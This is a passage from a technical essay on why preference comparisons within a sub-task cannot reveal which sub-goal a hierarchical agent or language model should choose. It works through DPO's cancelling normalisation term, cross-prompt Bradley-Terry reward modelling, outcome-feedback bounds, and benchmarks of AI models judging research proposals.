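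An agent that learns how to do tasks but not which one to choose resembles the one in Yan and Lipton's proposition, but the cause is different. In the rescue and household tasks, a reward based only on the current state and action can't represent the instruction, because the state doesn't record which sub-task came before. In the two-argument example, the reward function can represent a preference for A or B, but the comparisons don't determine which is correct. The kitchen instruction could have been written as a single reward, but only one of GPT-4o's attempts succeeded.

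### What the baselines leave out

None of the experiments with MENTOR, PIPER, DIPPER or written rewards included an agent that learned from low-level comparisons alone, and Le and colleagues used no comparisons in their experiments. In MENTOR, PIPER and DIPPER, the low level learned mainly from an automatic reward for reaching sub-goals, so nobody compared two attempts at the same sub-task.

The baselines without a hierarchy can't replace a test of low-level comparisons in a hierarchical agent, because they compare behaviour without regard to options. A pair can therefore include behaviour from two different options and show which is better. When these baselines fail, the more likely reasons are that the tasks are long and rewards are rare. Together, the systems show that high-level feedback can help hierarchical agents learn, which fits the theory, but they don't show that low-level comparisons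 would have failed.

### An experiment that would test the proposition

Researchers could run the two-argument example with human labellers. They would prepare careful and careless drafts of a short report on each argument and randomly split the labellers into two groups. One group would read a brief that makes A the better argument, and the other would read one that makes B better. Both groups would compare the same drafts, and the agent would see their answers but not the brief.

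The experiment would vary the number of cross-option comparisons. The last column shows how often the agent should choose the right argument if care is worth 1, the right argument is worth 2, and people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Comparisons within an argument | Comparisons between arguments | Right choices expected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 24 | 1 | 88% |
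| 22 | 3 | 96% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% |

Each row would need about 40 runs with fresh answers, half from each group, so that an agent that always chose A would be right in exactly half of them. The gap between having no cross-option comparisons and having one would be about four times its standard error. All five rows would take 8,000 answers, or about 133 hours of labelling at a minute per answer.

MENTOR could be tested in a similar way. People would give 180 comparisons, either between two sub-goals or between two attempts at the same sub-goal. The researchers would have to remove every other signal about which sub-goals are good, because MENTOR eventually succeeded without any labels.

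With real people, the first two rows might not be 50 per cent. Labellers who think B is the wrong argument may read drafts about it less attentively, and pick the careful draft 65 per cent of the time instead of 73. Researchers could detect this by comparing the two groups' answers about the same drafts. About 260 answers per group would make the gap twice its standard error, and the experiment would supply about 1,900.

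Even then, the agent could use the gap only if it could interpret it. Some labellers might instead look harder for faults in an argument they dislike, and so pick the careful draft more often. The agent would need at least a few cross-option comparisons to learn which habit its labellers have.

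## Does the same gap arise when language models are trained on preferences?

The same gap arises if the model chooses its own sub-goals. Trainers usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, so any reward offset shared by all answers to that prompt cancels. When an agent on a long job writes prompts for itself, such as "build the search page with an index", that offset is the value of the sub-goal, so these comparisons can't show which sub-goal is better.

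### The term that cancels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes deliberate use of this cancellation. It aims for a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this training. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, let π and π_ref be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to that answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty. DPO starts from the solution to this control problem, as *From Approximation to Emergence* sets out:

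π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every answer a language model could give. But the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Trainers can therefore fit the model's probabilities directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model.

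The last term is also the highest value the training objective can reach on prompt *x*, which is the trained model's average reward minus the penalty. A high-level policy would need this number to decide whether *x* is a good sub-goal. The nested logit model in economics uses almost the same formula for the value of a whole group of alternatives.

### A coding agent with two designs

Suppose an agent must add a search page to an online shop. It can build an index of the products in advance, or it can scan the whole catalogue for each search. The index is better for a shop with a million products, and the simpler scan is better for a shop with fifty. Programmers compare tidy and messy code for the same design. The reference model writes tidy and messy code equally often, and β is 1.

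| Code | Return, large shop | Return, small shop | Probability after DPO, given the design | ln(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, tidy | 4 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.38 |
| Index, messy | 3 | 1 | 0.269 | −0.62 |
| Scan, tidy | 2 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.38 |
| Scan, messy | 1 | 3 | 0.269 | −0.62 |

The last two columns are the same for both shops. In the large shop, the missing term is 3.62 for the index and 1.62 for the scan. In the small shop, the two values are swapped. Adding 3.62 to the first two entries in the last column recovers the true returns of 4 and 3.

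An agent that chose a design by the last column would find a tie here, but only because the reference model was equally good at both. If the reference model had already written tidy code for 90 per cent of scans, DPO would raise that to 96 per cent, and the entry for a tidy scan would be 0.07 instead of 0.38. The agent would then prefer the index in both shops, only because the model had more room to improve at writing indexes.

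### Where the prompt ends

The gap disappears if the prompt is only the user's request, "add a search page", and programmers compare complete answers, because each answer then includes the choice of design. In the large shop, a programmer prefers a tidy index to a tidy scan 88 per cent of the time, and a model trained with DPO on enough such pairs also chooses the index 88 per cent of the time.

Whether a comparison reflects the value of the agent's design therefore depends largely on where trainers split its work into prompt and answer. If they split it after the agent has settled on a design, both continuations share that design, so its value cancels out. If they split it just before, the two continuations can contain different designs. But when the job is too long to read, people may see only the sentence announcing the design and have to imagine how well the agent would carry it out.

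### Comparisons across prompts

In some uses of Bradley-Terry, every competitor meets many others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of chatbot arenas, where people vote on answers from competing models. One such arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In reward modeling, by contrast, trainers typically compare each answer with only one other. *N* answers then give *N*/2 comparisons, and the comparison graph has *N*/2 separate pieces, each with its own unknown constant.

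Training still works because the reward model does not learn a separate number for each answer. It computes the reward from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer together, and so applies what it learns from one pair to others. Sun and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently regular rewards, a neural network trained this way predicts people's preferences with an error that shrinks towards zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound falls in proportion to

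n^(−s/(s + d)),

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* is the length of the embedding and *s* is larger for smoother rewards. If *s* is 4 and *d* is 36, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as much data. Embeddings of language are usually much longer than 36, so the theorem is a poor guide to how many comparisons trainers need.

The theorem measures error in preference probabilities. When both answers share a prompt, adding the same constant to their rewards does not change these probabilities. Sun and colleagues describe the reward as learned up to an additive constant, but if all the pairs are same-prompt pairs, that constant can differ for every prompt unless the embedding links the constants across prompts.

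Their mathematics does not require the two answers to share a prompt, and they find no inherent advantage in this usual restriction. They argue that comparisons across prompts are better, and they test such comparisons as part of more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and two datasets. Their argument is about the quality of annotation, not about choosing between prompts. A more accurate label is not always more useful, depending on what is being learned. In the large shop, a programmer correctly prefers tidy to messy code for the same design 73 per cent of the time, and a tidy index to a messy scan 95 per cent of the time. The second kind of label is more accurate, but much of that accuracy comes from the difference between the designs, so it is less useful for learning to write tidy code. It is the only one of the two that is useful for learning which design to choose.

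Annotators' personal tastes also have more effect on comparisons across prompts. In Sun and colleagues' account of Bradley-Terry, people disagree because each annotator adds a private bias to the value of each answer. A programmer who dislikes indexes marks down two versions of an index equally, so the dislike doesn't affect that comparison, but it does affect a comparison between an index and a scan. Trainers who want to learn how good a design is should therefore ask several people.

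### When the right order is not enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because its job is to help pick the best one. They propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry that works with any ordinary binary classifier. Requiring only a correct ranking is reasonable for a chatbot but not for an agent that adds up rewards over a plan. Suppose one plan has two sub-goals worth 3 each, and another has sub-goals worth 5 and 0.5. The first plan is better, by 6 to 5.5. A reward model that output the square of each value would still rank the sub-goals correctly, but the second plan would score higher, by 25.25 to 18.

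Training on same-prompt pairs causes a further problem if the classifier scores each answer by itself. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so the answers to each prompt win half their comparisons on average, whether the prompt was a good sub-goal or a bad one. The scores therefore measure only how good an answer is relative to other answers to the same prompt.

### Long tasks judged in parts or as a whole

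Recursive summarisation, which Wu and colleagues applied to books in 2021, is an early example of training a language model on parts of a task that people could not easily judge as a whole. The model summarises short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covers the book. With passages of 1,000 words and summaries of 100, a book of 100,000 words needs 100 summaries at the bottom level, 10 at the next and 1 at the top. To compare two candidates for any of these 111 summaries, a person reads only about 1,200 words.

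If a fixed rule divides the book, the model has no sub-goals to choose, so the option offsets do no harm. The model must still decide which events matter most to the story, but it does this within its upper-level summaries. Two summaries of the same ten passages can give space to different events, and people's preferences between them show which events they consider important. The gap would return if the model could choose which chapters to read and people compared only summaries of the same chapter. Even with a fixed rule, a reader at the upper levels who sees only the lower summaries can't tell if one of them left out a vital clue.

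Shani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people compare whole conversations instead of single replies. A tutor, for instance, might begin by explaining a topic or by asking what the student already knows. Comparing a conversation that starts with the question to one that starts with an explanation could show whether the tutor should ask first, which comparing two explanations would not. But each judgement then covers every decision in the conversation, so the learning algorithm has to work out which decisions made the difference.

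### How much can a final outcome teach?

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this difficulty for an agent that receives one score at the end of each attempt. On average, the score equals the sum of the rewards for all the steps. It includes the worth of each option, so none of that worth cancels out.

Their algorithm chooses the most optimistic combination of rewards and values that still fits the scores. It then follows the resulting policy for the first step only, for the first two steps, and so on, each time finishing the attempt with a fixed reference policy. This variation helps to separate the contributions of different steps. The number of attempts needed is roughly proportional to

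C × d × H³ / ε²,

where *H* is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error, *d* measures the complexity of the possible reward and value functions, and *C*, called coverability, is small if one fixed mixture of situations and actions covers whatever any policy would encounter. Total reward lies between 0 and 1. Comparisons of complete attempts, with errors that follow Bradley-Terry, can be as efficient as scores.

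Hierarchy could greatly reduce the amount of outcome feedback needed. For a job of 100 steps, H³ is 1,000,000. If low-level comparisons have already taught the agent to carry out its options, and it only has to choose five options in sequence, H³ is 125. The bound would be 8,000 times smaller, provided that *C* and *d* were no larger in the shorter problem.

Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards. An error in the reward model can keep the agent from making the attempts that would correct that error, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough. For example, a coding agent whose reward model undervalues scans might never build one, and so never see the outcome that would correct the reward model.

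Chen and colleagues prove that in some two-step tasks, an agent learning from outcome feedback needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of reward features, even when it knows the dynamics completely. With a reward for each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

A small example shows how this can happen. An agent chooses a design, represented by a unit vector of *d* settings, and then builds it. One design is ideal. Let *u* be the dot product of the chosen and ideal vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for designs closer to the ideal. The agent earns (1 + u)/4 at the design stage. At the building stage, it earns (1 − u)/4 if *u* is at most 1/2, and 1/8 otherwise. For most designs, the gain at one stage cancels the loss at the other, and the total is exactly 1/2. Only designs with *u* above 1/2 earn more, up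 to 0.625 for the ideal one.

| Settings | Attempts needed with an exact rating of the design stage | Share of designs with a total above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.9% |
| 50 | 50 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 in 20 million |

The agent can calculate the ideal combination of settings by varying one at a time if it gets ratings for the design stage. If it gets only final scores, all unsuccessful designs look equally good, so it has to search until it happens on a better one. Final scores do eventually reveal the best design, which comparisons within a sub-task may never do, but that advantage would be of little practical use with 100 settings.

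### Can AI models supply the missing judgement?

If people have no time to compare sub-goals, trainers might ask another AI model to do it. Research is a demanding test of this, because the choice of project can matter more than how well it is carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

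Most of these pairs are cross-option comparisons. An AI model wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts, and ten researchers scored them on a fixed scale from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (a proposal from a full-time safety researcher). Baig and colleagues used these scores to compare proposals written for different prompts, which is sound only if a 3 means much the same thing for every prompt.

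The results suggest that it roughly did. For judgements that researchers made with strong confidence and after discussion, other researchers agreed about 68 per cent of the time on proposals for the same prompt and 64 per cent on proposals for different prompts. Among pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, the figures were 83 and 79 per cent. The scores for different prompts could come from different people, which by itself would lower agreement. The 83 per cent figure is imprecise because only 19 same-prompt comparisons had a gap that large.

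Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, counting judgements at all levels of confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They disagreed most often because they had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise (23 per cent of cases), or because they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21 per cent). In 17 per cent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. The models had no discussion stage, so the gap between 60 and 77 per cent partly reflects the different procedures.

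Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and no other model clearly beat chance. One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Their explanations relied on the prompt in 42 per cent of same-prompt cases and 5 per cent of the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs rose by 17 percentage points. An AI judge of sub-goals may similarly reward work that fits the sub-goal and overlook whether the sub-goal was worth pursuing.

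In the shop example, choosing the wrong design means a loss of 2. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time reduces the average loss from 1, for a coin toss, to 0.8, while one that is right 77 per cent of the time reduces it to 0.46. A majority of eleven independent judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, would be right about 75 per cent of the time, but eleven answers from the same model are not independent. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and a majority vote would not correct an error with a common cause. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which was right 48 per cent of the time at its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent at its highest.

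*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of research ideas without asking for anyone's opinion. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities both in the literature they cited and in the ideas they proposed. This standard favours ideas that people were likely to pursue anyway, so a good proposal that nobody took up counts against the model.

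AI does much better when it can try something and measure the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) set the research problem and let each model design a series of experiments. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them, so differences in the results came from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

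*TasteVal* gives a model numbers from its own experiments, while *TASTE* requires a verdict before anyone has done the work. A coding agent can often get its own numbers by building rough versions of both designs and timing them on the shop's catalogue. This takes extra work on a design it will throw away, but both designs are measured on the same scale, so the difference between them does not cancel.
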